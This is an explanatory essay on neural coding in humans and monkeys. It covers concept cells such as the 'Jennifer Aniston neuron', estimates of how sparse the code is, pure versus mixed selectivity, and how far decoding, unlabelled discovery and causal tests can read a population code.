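# Concept Cells and Mixed Selectivity: How Readable Is the Brain's Own Code?

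## Neurons, selectivity and what it means to read a neural code

A neural code is the relation between the activity of neurons and what that activity stands for, such as a face in view, a rule to follow or a movement about to begin. Neuroscientists study it by recording neurons while a person or an animal looks at pictures or performs a task, then working out how much they could have inferred about the picture or task from the recording alone. In the human medial temporal lobe, a region central to memory that contains the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, some neurons, called concept cells, respond to one person and almost nothing else. In the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, many neurons show mixed selectivity, which means they respond to combinations of unrelated things, such as a certain object but only during a certain task. Researchers can label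 a concept cell with a person's name, but there is no obvious word for what most prefrontal neurons respond to.

### Spikes and electrodes

A neuron sends signals to other neurons as electrical pulses, called spikes, each about a millisecond long. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, and a neuron's selectivity is the set of stimuli or task conditions that change its firing rate. A tuning curve plots the firing rate against some property of the stimulus. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported neurons in the visual cortex that fired most for a slit of light at one particular angle. The tuning curve of such a neuron might peak at 45 degrees and fall off on either side.

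Recording a single neuron requires a wire next to it. The human recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons implant electrodes in these patients, typically for seven to ten days, to find where the seizures start and whether they can remove that tissue. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes the usual device, a hollow rod 1.25 mm across with a bundle of 40-micrometre wires running through it. Eight of the wires record and a ninth serves as a reference. Each wire picks up spikes from several nearby cells, which researchers later separate by the shape of their spikes. Patients do the experiments in their hospital rooms, on a laptop in *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons*. Doctors place the rods on clinical grounds alone, so researchers can record only from the regions the doctors chose.

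These recordings capture few neurons per patient. The dataset in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* covers 29 patients with about ten bundles of recording wires each, which works out at 79 neurons per patient, or roughly one per wire. A single session can give fewer. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* reports an average of 33, spread over seven brain areas. The medial temporal lobe alone holds something like a billion neurons, so even if all 79 were there, they would make up fewer than one in ten million.

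Monkeys allow more control because experimenters can choose the region, train the animal on a task, and move the electrode to reach new cells. *Electrode Arrays for Detecting and Modulating Deep Brain Neural Information in Primates* describes a method used by McMahon and colleagues, who passed a bundle of microwires through a catheter towards the temporal cortex and steered it with a small adjustable drive. This let them follow the visual responses of single neurons over long periods. But a monkey study may still include only a few hundred cells.

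The sample is also skewed, because a neuron that stays silent until its one picture comes up will go unnoticed unless somebody happens to show that picture. It is just as easy to overestimate a neuron's selectivity, since one that fires for one picture in a hundred might also fire for a thousand others that nobody tried. When a paper reports that a neuron responds "only" to something, "only" means among the things tested.

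### One cell or many

The idea that a single neuron might represent a whole object predates any good evidence for it. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to William James, who in 1890 imagined a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness was attached. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

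In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb gave the democratic side a mechanism. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together then link up into a "cell assembly". *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* explains that the assembly contains closed loops, so its activity can outlast the stimulus that started it. This is why Hebb saw assemblies as a possible basis for thought. One assembly can also set off another, and Hebb called such a series a "phase sequence", his version of a train of thought.

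In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued the other side. He suggested that the top of the visual hierarchy should contain "gnostic" neurons, each responding to a particular face, hand or place, and that these should cluster in separate fields of the cortex. He was extrapolating from Hubel and Wiesel's finding that neurons become more selective from one stage of the visual system to the next. He also had medical evidence, because damage to certain areas leaves some patients unable to recognise faces while most of their vision survives.

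Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who knew nothing of Konorski's proposal, told his students at MIT a tall story about a neurosurgeon. The surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in any pose or picture, and removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy wakes up knowing what a mother is but has no idea that he ever had one. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers, which is why the idea is known as the "grandmother cell". In 1972 Horace Barlow took a middle position in *Single Units and Sensation*. He proposed that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, which he called cardinal cells because there are more cardinals than popes. Each cell would stand for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

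Hardly anybody defended exactly one cell per concept. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Gross points out that there might be many grandmother cells for one grandmother, so that losing a couple would do no harm. The two camps disagree about how much an observer can learn from a single cell in the group. On Konorski's view, you could record from one gnostic neuron and know that grandmother was there. In an ensemble code, one neuron responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across them identifies her.

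Much of the later argument suffered from loose definitions. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that nobody settled whether a grandmother cell should respond to sight alone or also to a voice or a smell, or whether it should respond to *my* grandmother or to any grandmother. The terms "sparse" and "distributed" are more useful. In a sparse code, each item activates few neurons and each neuron responds to few items. In a distributed code, the pattern of activity across many neurons identifies the item. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can represent ten items if each item has its own neuron, 120 if exactly three neurons are on at a time, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if every pattern counts. Distributed codes can therefore represent far more items, but learning something new about one item tends to disturb the others that share its neurons.

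The surgeon in Lettvin's joke also runs a proper experiment. After finding the cells that respond to mothers, he removes them and checks what Portnoy has lost. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) applies the same test to argue against grandmother cells. It found no reported case of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object, and counts this as evidence that grandmother cells play no causal role. This is weak evidence, because if several thousand redundant cells are scattered among millions of others, no stroke or injury will remove exactly those cells, and we would expect no such patients whether the cells matter or not. But the demand for causal evidence is fair, and recordings alone cannot meet it.

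### Pure and mixed selectivity

Suppose we record from a neuron while a subject looks at four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. Here are three ways the neuron might respond, in spikes per second.

| Picture | Pure | Linear mixed | Nonlinear mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Red square | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Green circle | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Green square | 5 | 5 | 5 |

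With pure selectivity the firing depends on one variable only, here colour. With linear mixed selectivity it is a sum of separate effects: start from 5, add 10 for red, add 10 for a circle. With nonlinear mixed selectivity no such sum works. Red alone adds nothing and a circle alone adds nothing, yet the two together add 20. One equation covers all three cases:

rate = *a* + *b* × (red) + *c* × (circle) + *d* × (red and circle)

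Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false. The neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity whenever *d*, the interaction term, is not zero. Researchers classify real neurons in much the same way. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* fitted each neuron's firing rate with and without an interaction term and compared the two models.

Nonlinear mixing can arise from a simple mechanism. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, describe a neuron that adds up its inputs and fires only when the total passes a threshold. If the colour input and the shape input are each too weak to reach the threshold alone, the neuron fires only when both arrive. Tye and colleagues regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mostly where signals enter the sensory systems or leave the motor ones. The categories also have no sharp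 boundaries. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, say that the sensory, decision-making and motor areas they consider almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree.

These labels depend heavily on what the experimenter chose to vary. Averaged over shapes, the nonlinear neuron's responses in the last column are 15 for red and 5 for green, the same as the pure colour neuron's. An experimenter who ignored shape would therefore label both neurons "colour". One who used only squares would conclude that the nonlinear neuron did not respond to colour. One who thought of "red circle" as a single thing, as we think of a grandmother, would call it a grandmother cell for red circles. The difference between a concept cell and a nonlinear mixed neuron is therefore whether people have a word for the combination, so the two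 are not opposites by definition.

### Four senses of "readable"

The claim that a neural code is readable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

*Single-neuron reading* means putting a label on one neuron. This works for the pure neuron in the table, where 15 spikes per second means red, but not for the linear mixed neuron, where the same rate could mean a red square or a green circle. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* describes the same problem in real prefrontal recordings, where researchers cannot unambiguously assign a firing rate to one state of one variable.

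*Decoding* means extracting a chosen variable from many neurons at once. The standard tool is a linear decoder, a weighted sum of firing rates:

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* stands for the firing rates and *w* for the weights. The researcher fits the weights on trials where the answer is known, then tests the decoder on trials that were not used for fitting. Suppose we record the linear mixed neuron together with a second one, which starts from 5 and adds 10 for red and 10 for a *square*. The two rates sum to 40 for anything red and 20 for anything green. The first rate minus the second is 10 for circles and −10 for squares. Both variables can therefore be decoded perfectly, even though each neuron responds to both.

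*Unlabelled discovery* means finding the variables without being told what they are. If an analyst with no record of the pictures plots the firing rates of those two neurons against each other, the rates form four clumps at the corners of a square. The analyst might guess that the rates depend on two independent variables, each with two values. That would be a discovery, but someone would still have to look at the pictures to learn that one of the variables is colour.

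*Causal confirmation* means intervening to show that the system uses the information we read from it. An experimenter could stimulate the "red" neurons with electric current while a monkey looks at a green circle, and see whether the monkey reports red.

A decoder finds only the variable it was fitted to find, so even an accurate one can leave much of a neural code unread. A decoder fitted for colour may reach 100% accuracy while the same neurons also carry information about shape, the animal's thirst and many other variables that nobody tested. Its accuracy does not show that the list of variables is complete, or that colour is a natural way to divide up what the neurons are doing.

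Success also depends on the kind of decoder. Suppose a linear decoder must separate red circles and green squares from red squares and green circles, using one pure colour neuron and one pure shape neuron. Code red and circle as 1 and green and square as 0, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights on the colour and shape neurons and *t* the threshold. The decoder needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t* for the red circle and 0 > *t* for the green square, but *w*₁ < *t* for the red square and *w*₂ < *t* for the green circle. Adding the first pair gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, and adding the second gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 2*t*, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. Adding a nonlinear mixed neuron to the population solves the problem, which is one reason theorists care about the dimensionality of a code, the number of independent directions that its responses span. A nonlinear decoder could solve the task with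 the two pure neurons alone. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* makes this point about a navigation task with the same structure, and adds that the brain has mechanisms that could support nonlinear decoding. A claim that a population lacks some information may therefore mean only that a linear decoder could not extract it.

The brain may not use the information that a decoder can extract from its neurons. The retina is the clearest example. All the visual information you have about a face passes through it, so a powerful enough decoder could identify your grandmother from retinal activity, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises her. Deeper in the brain, it is harder to tell whether information is used or merely present. A region might carry information about colour only because colour affects its inputs, while the neurons that control the animal's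 report depend on a different region. Causal evidence can also come without any decoding. Patients who lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage showed that a region mattered long before anyone had recorded a neuron there.

This leaves open how behaviour relates to the code. One monkey might sort red things from green with pure colour neurons and another with mixed ones, and their behaviour would look the same. If a learner reliably treats red and green differently, something inside it must differ between the two cases, and some decoder, perhaps a very complicated one, could detect the difference. That is a weak guarantee, since activity in the retina already differs between red and green. The harder question, for a monkey, a person or an artificial network, is whether behaviour that shows human concepts implies that someone could look inside the learner, find those concepts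 without knowing in advance what to look for, and show that the learner uses them.

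## Concept cells: neurons that respond to one person

Recordings from eight epilepsy patients in Los Angeles brought the grandmother cell back into serious discussion. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, were following up odd results from earlier sessions. One recording site had responded only to three completely different images of Bill Clinton, another only to the Beatles, and another only to the basketball player Michael Jordan. These responses could have been to some visual detail that the pictures of each person or group happened to share, so the researchers deliberately looked for such cells and then varied the pictures as much as they could.

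### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

Each patient began with a screening session, usually early in the morning. A laptop showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times in shuffled order, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face. The team then picked out every picture that had made at least one cell respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight views of each of those people or things, with different clothes, sizes and angles. They tried to do this soon after the screening, because recording conditions can change within a few hours and the same cell may no longer be detectable.

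The researchers counted a cell's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over the picture's six presentations. They classed this as a response only if the median was at least two spikes and exceeded the cell's average count before the pictures by five standard deviations. This threshold is strict, and much of the later disagreement is about where to set it.

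The team recorded 993 units. A single unit is one neuron, judging by the spike shapes, and a multi-unit is a group of neighbouring neurons whose spikes the researchers could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those that did responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown.

The most famous of these was a neuron in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. The neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, averaging 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each picture appeared. It was almost silent at baseline, averaging 0.02 spikes in 700 milliseconds. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another patient had a neuron in the right hippocampus that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to Berry in costume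 as Catwoman, but not to other Catwomen.

To check that such patterns were not due to chance, the team measured how well each unit's spike counts separated pictures of its preferred person from all the other pictures. They lowered a spike-count threshold step by step from a very high value, and at each step plotted the share of the person's pictures above it against the share of other pictures above it. The area under this curve is 1 if every picture of the person draws more spikes than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the unit responds to the person no differently. A unit counted as invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responsive units met this criterion, with a median area of 0.94. Thirty-eight of these responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

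Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, which may have combined signals from two neurons with one preference each, but the other two were single units.

One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera, so the response matched what the patient thought the building was. This is weaker evidence than the Halle Berry cell, since the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike. However, the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera".

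### Names and voices

A written name shares no visual features with a face, so a cell that responds to both is hard to explain as a detector of a hairstyle or jawline. In the 2005 experiment, only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person and that person's name but to no other name.

Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), using three pictures of each person, the written name, and the name in a computer's voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their descriptions of two cells. One, in the hippocampus, responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The other, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein in all of them and to nothing else in the session. Such invariance across the senses was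 more common in areas higher in the medial temporal lobe's hierarchy. The 2009 paper also found that these responses could form within a day or two, so experience must shape at least some of them. Such cells can also respond to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes an amygdala neuron that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word.

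Researchers use the term "concept cell" with varying strictness. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) reserve it for units that respond to exactly one picture and also to the matching written name. They found 339 responsive units in 17 patients and excluded 25 that responded to more than one picture. Of the remaining 314, 86 (27%) also responded to the name and so counted as concept cells. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

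The first half of the definition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the team confirmed the responses in an evening session that used at most twelve pictures. But these cells also fired while patients recalled a story. In the hippocampus and amygdala, their firing rates were higher in the five seconds before the preferred picture appeared as feedback than before other pictures, and nothing on the screen at that moment could explain the difference.

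### How many concepts does one cell respond to?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell stood for only one person. They pointed out that half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a patient could recognise, yet they kept finding pictures that made cells fire. If the Aniston cell responded only to Aniston, finding it with about a hundred pictures would have been remarkably lucky.

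In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into a number. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the items a person knows that make a given neuron respond. They began by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to *k* of *n* pictures, Bayes' rule then gives

probability of *a* ∝ *a*ᵏ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

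This curve peaks at *k*/*n*. If a neuron responds to one of a hundred pictures, the curve peaks at 1%, even if the neuron is a perfect grandmother cell. For somebody who knows 20,000 concepts, 1% would mean 200 concepts. If the neuron responds to none of the hundred, the curve peaks at zero but still leaves a 36% chance that *a* is above 1%.

Because one neuron provides little information, Waydo and colleagues pooled the neurons in each session, including the unresponsive ones, and averaged the curves from 34 sessions with 1,425 units. The average estimate of *a* was 0.54% with the five-standard-deviation criterion and 1.2% with a looser criterion of three standard deviations. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

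If each neuron responds to 0.54% of objects and an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes have about a billion neurons, so each object would activate around five million. The surgeon in Lettvin's story removed 18,000 mother cells. By this estimate he would have had to remove around five million, each of which would also have responded to a hundred or so other things.

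The estimate could be too low or too high. It would be too low if some of the silent neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects, because the others would then respond to more items than the average suggests. Leaving out half of the silent neurons raised the estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. It could be too high because electrodes miss most of the neurons in range, which never fire during the session, and because the pictures included a disproportionate number of celebrities and relatives, who probably evoke more responses than the average item. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figure as an upper bound. They also consider the possibility that the cells signal how recent or familiar a picture is. In that case, the relevant set might be a few hundred items that the memory system is currently tracking, and a cell could respond to only one or a few of them.

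### Why a cell can look single-concept

If a cell responds to 0.5% of the 20,000 concepts a patient knows, it responds to 100 of them. Suppose the patient sees pictures of 100 concepts chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹, or 30%. So the chance that it responds to at least one is 39%, and 77% of the cells that respond at all (30 out of 39) respond to exactly one. The experimenter would see a cell that fires for one person and not for the 99 other people and things shown, with no sign that it also responds to 99 concepts that weren't shown.

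A follow-up session does little to reveal a cell's other concepts, because it mostly shows new views of people already found in the screening. It tests whether the cell responds to Aniston in a different dress, but hardly tests whether it also responds to an old teacher or a brand of car. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one more of the cell's concepts, the experimenter would need pictures of about 600 further people or things. At the usual pace of a hundred pictures in half an hour, that would take three hours, which is long enough to lose the cell. Films and spoken stories present far more concepts per hour, so they are a better way to look for other concepts. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* describes the Aniston, Berry and Winfrey cells, along with one for Luke Skywalker, but no session of this length could support the claim in its title.

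A larger dataset gives a rough check on the arithmetic. For *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed the same 100 images to 25 patients and recorded 4,917 units. If every cell responded to exactly one of 20,000 concepts, about 25 of these units would have responded to the images, but 785 did. Some of those must be false alarms, and common objects and animals are not a random sample of everything a person knows, but neither seems likely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

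The recordings also differ from the example in the other direction. In the example, 77% of responsive cells would respond to just one picture, but Reber and colleagues found 57% in the hippocampus, 54% in the entorhinal cortex, 43% in the amygdala and 35% in the parahippocampal cortex. The sessions that Waydo and colleagues analysed had a similar mismatch. At a sparseness of 0.54%, they expected about 16 responsive units in a typical session. They found only 8, but those 8 responded to nearly as many pictures as expected from 16.

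Both mismatches make sense if cells differ in how selective they are. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this on a different set of recordings, using counts of the neurons that responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. A model in which every neuron responds to the same fraction of items fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fitted well, with 7% of the neurons responding to 2.6% of items and the other 93% to only 0.1%. Out of 20,000 concepts, a neuron in the smaller group would respond to 520 and one in the larger group to 20.

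This difference in selectivity affects which neurons get into papers. With 100 pictures, a neuron that responds to 2.6% of pictures has a 93% chance of responding to at least one, while a neuron that responds to 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. The less selective neurons would therefore make up about two-fifths of all responsive cells, despite being 7% of hippocampal neurons. About 64% of responsive cells should respond to exactly one picture, which is closer to the 57% that Reber and colleagues found. The typical hippocampal neuron would then be far more selective than the average responsive one, though it would still respond to more than one concept.

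### On or off

The earlier experiments had shown each picture only six times, which is too few to tell whether a cell responds equally to every picture of its person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, raised the number of presentations to 30. Six patients in Buenos Aires saw three pictures of each person, read the person's name and heard it spoken. Of 450 units, 35 responded. One hippocampal neuron's firing rate rose from about 4 to about 14 spikes per second for the actor Jackie Chan, averaged over his pictures and his written and spoken name.

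Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the late stage of the visual system that feeds into the medial temporal lobe, usually have graded responses. A neuron might fire strongly for a face seen from the front and less as the face turns away, so its firing rate carries information about the view. In the medial temporal lobe, Rey and colleagues found nearly all-or-none responses. Most pictures either drove a cell to about its maximum or left it at baseline. When two pictures of the same person both produced a response, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 20% of cases, and in timing in 8%. A decoder given the spike count from a single presentation could tell the pictures apart in only 7 of the 35 units.

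Even with 30 presentations, the test will miss small differences, so failing to find one does not prove that there is none. But the same test did find differences between pictures and names, in 35% of cases for written names and 37% for spoken ones. The choice of pictures may also have biased the result, since one of the three was included because the cell had already responded to it in the screening. Rey and colleagues therefore looked at the two new pictures alone. When a cell responded to one of them, it responded to the other 75% of the time.

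When a cell acts like a switch, an observer can easily tell whether it has responded but learns less from how strongly it did. Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one person. An earlier study by Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, found that when a cell responds to several items, they are mostly ones the patient associates with each other, and the cell usually responds to them in the same way. If a cell fires equally for Bill and Hillary Clinton, an observer can't tell from that cell alone which of them the patient is looking at.

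The difference must then lie in which other cells are active. Rey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that two pictures of Bill Clinton activate about 80% of the same cells, and that his picture and his written name share about 40%. They put the overlap at about 4% for pictures of Bill and Hillary Clinton, and below 1% for two people with no connection.

With so little overlap, a handful of cells could be enough to identify a person. When the cell that responds to 100 of 20,000 concepts fires, it narrows the possibilities to those 100. If a second cell with an unrelated list also fires, the two lists will share on average only half a concept besides the right one, and a third cell reduces that to about 0.0025. Associated people share more cells than this calculation assumes, so telling the Clintons apart would take more cells. But an observer needs the lists, and presenting 20,000 concepts at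 a hundred per half-hour would take 100 hours for each set of cells. Only one or two entries are known for each concept cell, so the label "Jennifer Aniston cell" covers only the part of the list that the experimenter happened to find.

### Categories across the population

Most studies of concept cells first discard every unit that fails the response criterion, but Reber and colleagues kept them all. They used 100 images, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, flowers, fruit, furniture and musical instruments. For each image, they listed the activity of all the units in a region, relative to each unit's baseline. They defined the distance between two images as one minus the correlation between their lists, so images that raised and lowered the activity of the same units were close together.

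Images from the same category were closer together than images from different categories in all four regions. A clustering algorithm given these distances, but no category labels, recovered the ten categories almost perfectly from the amygdala data, though it placed one computer among the musical instruments. It also put fruit next to prepared food and grouped birds with insects and wild animals. The hippocampus showed a further split between natural and man-made things. Simple measures of the images' visual similarity did not produce such groups.

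Of the four senses of "readable", this comes closest to unlabelled discovery. It is still an easy case, because the experimenters chose images that fall into ten clear groups. The patients also had to press a button to classify each image as natural or man-made, which might explain why the hippocampus separated those two categories.

A classifier trained on half of the images could also decode the categories of the other half far better than chance. When another classifier was used to identify the exact image, most of its errors were between images in the same category, such as two birds.

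Surprisingly, units that did not respond to any image showed a similar category structure. Their firing shifted too little between images to meet the criterion for a response, but the shifts were consistent across many units. A cell that seems to be either on or off under a high threshold may therefore also carry weak, graded information about many other things, and units that researchers exclude as unresponsive can help distinguish a bird from a trumpet.

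### The case for a broader code

Some researchers think that experimental methods largely explain why cells appear so selective. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, suspected that repeated viewing makes neurons more selective, so they recorded while patients told objects apart in a single session. Across 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, the average neuron encoded 26% of the objects. More neurons encoded several objects than just one (28% versus 18% in the hippocampus, 30% versus 19% in the amygdala).

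Repetition does not seem to explain the gap between 26% and the 0.54% reported by Waydo and colleagues. Valdez and colleagues showed each view of an object six times, as did Quian Quiroga and colleagues. In the 2005 data, responsive units were about equally selective in both sessions, responding to 3.1% of pictures in the first and 2.8% in the later one.

The definition of "encoding" probably matters more. Magyar and Collins note that one common measure of sparseness, which uses the whole range of firing rates, gives values of 30 to 40% for such neurons, while counting only strong responses gives less than 1%. The first measure can mostly reflect small variations in the low firing that nearly every picture produces. Reber and colleagues' findings in units that passed no threshold suggest that a neuron could respond strongly to very few objects while its weaker activity distinguishes many.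 Both figures could then be correct for the same neurons. Researchers do not yet know whether the rest of the brain uses the weak activity or only the strong bursts.

A more specific challenge concerns what makes the cells fire. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, describe "feature neurons", which respond to groups of faces that look alike, regardless of who the people are or whether the patient knows them. If every face is a point in a space where similar faces lie close together, a feature neuron responds to faces within some region of that space, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to light within some patch of the visual field. Researchers can also use the region to predict the neuron's responses to new faces.

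On this account, a cell could look like a concept cell merely because photographs of one person tend to resemble each other, so they all fall inside the cell's region, and the set happened to include no look-alike. Cao, Wang and their colleagues have since extended the idea to other objects. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,173 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus across four experiments. Patients simply looked at pictures in some experiments and did a memory task in others. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the code changes between two areas, with activity following axes of the feature space in the visual cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe and neurons responding within regions of that space in the medial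 temporal lobe.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that the work on faces showed each picture only once and counted any activity two standard deviations above baseline as a response, so many of the responses could be false positives. This is a serious objection because if a cell's activity varied randomly along a bell curve, about 2% of pictures would pass that criterion by chance, which is as many as concept cells typically respond to. They also find the regions arbitrary in shape, with weak responses inside many of them and strong ones outside. But the regions predicted responses to new faces, which regions drawn around randomly scattered false positives should not do. These predictions are therefore the best evidence for feature neurons.

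Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue from timing. Neurons that responded to a single identity did so after 438 milliseconds on average, which the two researchers consider too late for visual perception and more consistent with memory. This argument seems less decisive, because a late response could still depend on how a face looks.

Their more interesting objection is that looks and associations are hard to separate, since faces that are close together in feature space may also belong to people with something in common. They show a cell that responded to the actor Mr. T, including his written name, and also to Dolph Lundgren, who looks nothing like him. Both men played Sylvester Stallone's opponents in *Rocky* films, yet the cell did not respond to Stallone. Resemblance cannot explain this pattern, and association explains it only after the fact, because few people would have predicted that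 the cell would not respond to Stallone. A fair test would need strangers who look like the preferred person and close associates who do not, with enough presentations of each to rule out noise.

The feature account also has difficulty explaining responses to names, because a region of face space contains no written words. But only about a quarter of the selective units in Niediek and colleagues' study responded to the name, and the rest could still be responding to a certain kind of face or object.

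## Whether concept cells keep their meaning across contexts and after learning

Researchers label a concept cell based on its responses in one or two sessions, usually while the patient does little more than look at pictures. The label is useful outside those sessions only if the cell still fires for the same person, and not for others, when the patient is doing something else.

### Four pictures and five questions

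In rodents, what a hippocampal neuron responds to depends largely on context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested whether the same is true of people. They recorded from 3,109 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients over 49 sessions. Before each session, they showed the patient about 100 pictures and chose four, aiming to maximize the number of neurons that responded to exactly one of the four.

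Each trial started with a question, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?". Two of the four pictures then appeared one after the other, and the patient pressed a key to choose the one that answered the question. The question served as the context, since a patient might have to think about a biscuit's size in one trial and its price in the next. With five questions and 300 trials, each of the 20 combinations of picture and question came up 30 times.

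For each neuron, the team counted the spikes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared. They then ran an analysis of variance, which splits the differences between the 20 average counts into three parts. Suppose a neuron averages 22 spikes for a train after the question "Brighter?" and 2 spikes for each of the other 19 combinations of picture and question. Its overall average is 3 spikes.

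1. Average each picture over the five questions. The train gets 6 and every other picture gets 2. Differences between these four averages are the main effect of picture.
2. Average each question over the four pictures. "Brighter?" gets 7 and every other question gets 2. Differences between these five averages are the main effect of question.
3. Predict each combination by adding the two effects to the overall average. The train is 3 above average and "Brighter?" is 4 above, so together they should give 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 spikes. The neuron actually fires 22. Gaps like this between prediction and result are the interaction.

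The team compared each part with how much the neuron's counts varied between repeats of the same combination. They accepted an effect only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand. At that threshold, about three of the 3,109 neurons would be false positives for each effect.

They found a main effect of picture in 597 neurons, 524 of which had no main effect of question. They found a main effect of question in 200 neurons and an interaction in only 50. These groups overlap, because a neuron like the one in the example can have all three effects. In terms of pure and mixed selectivity, the 735 neurons with at least one effect divide up like this:

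| Selectivity | Effects above the threshold | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Picture only | 511 |
| Pure | Question only | 119 |
| Linear mixed | Picture and question, no interaction | 55 |
| Nonlinear mixed | Interaction, with or without main effects | 50 |

One of the pure neurons responded to a biscuit whatever the question, and another responded to all four pictures whenever the question was "Older?". Of the 597 neurons with a picture effect, 511 (86%) showed no sign of depending on the question. The count of 524 is slightly too high because it includes 13 neurons with an interaction, meaning that the question affected how they responded to particular pictures.

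Neurons with a picture effect and neurons with a question effect are mostly separate populations, but they overlap more than they would by chance. Overall, 12% of neurons with a picture effect also had a question effect, compared with 5% of other neurons. In the hippocampus, 21% of the neurons that an observer might label with a picture also changed their firing with the question, compared with 7% of other neurons.

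The line between linear and nonlinear mixing is also less certain than it looks in the table. One of the team's example neurons responded only to a picture of a hamburger, and responded more strongly when the question was "Last seen in real life?". That pattern is nonlinear, because the question changed the neuron's response to the hamburger but not to the other pictures. Some of the 55 neurons could have similar interactions that were too weak to pass the test.

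### What the counts leave out

The researchers chose the four pictures because neurons had responded to them, which helps explain why picture effects outnumber question effects three to one. More importantly, the screening could detect a cell that responds to biscuits, but not one that responds to biscuits only when the patient is thinking about their price. If cells for such combinations are as selective as concept cells, an experiment with four pictures and five questions would miss nearly all of them. The 50 interactions are therefore better evidence that combination cells exist than that they are rare.

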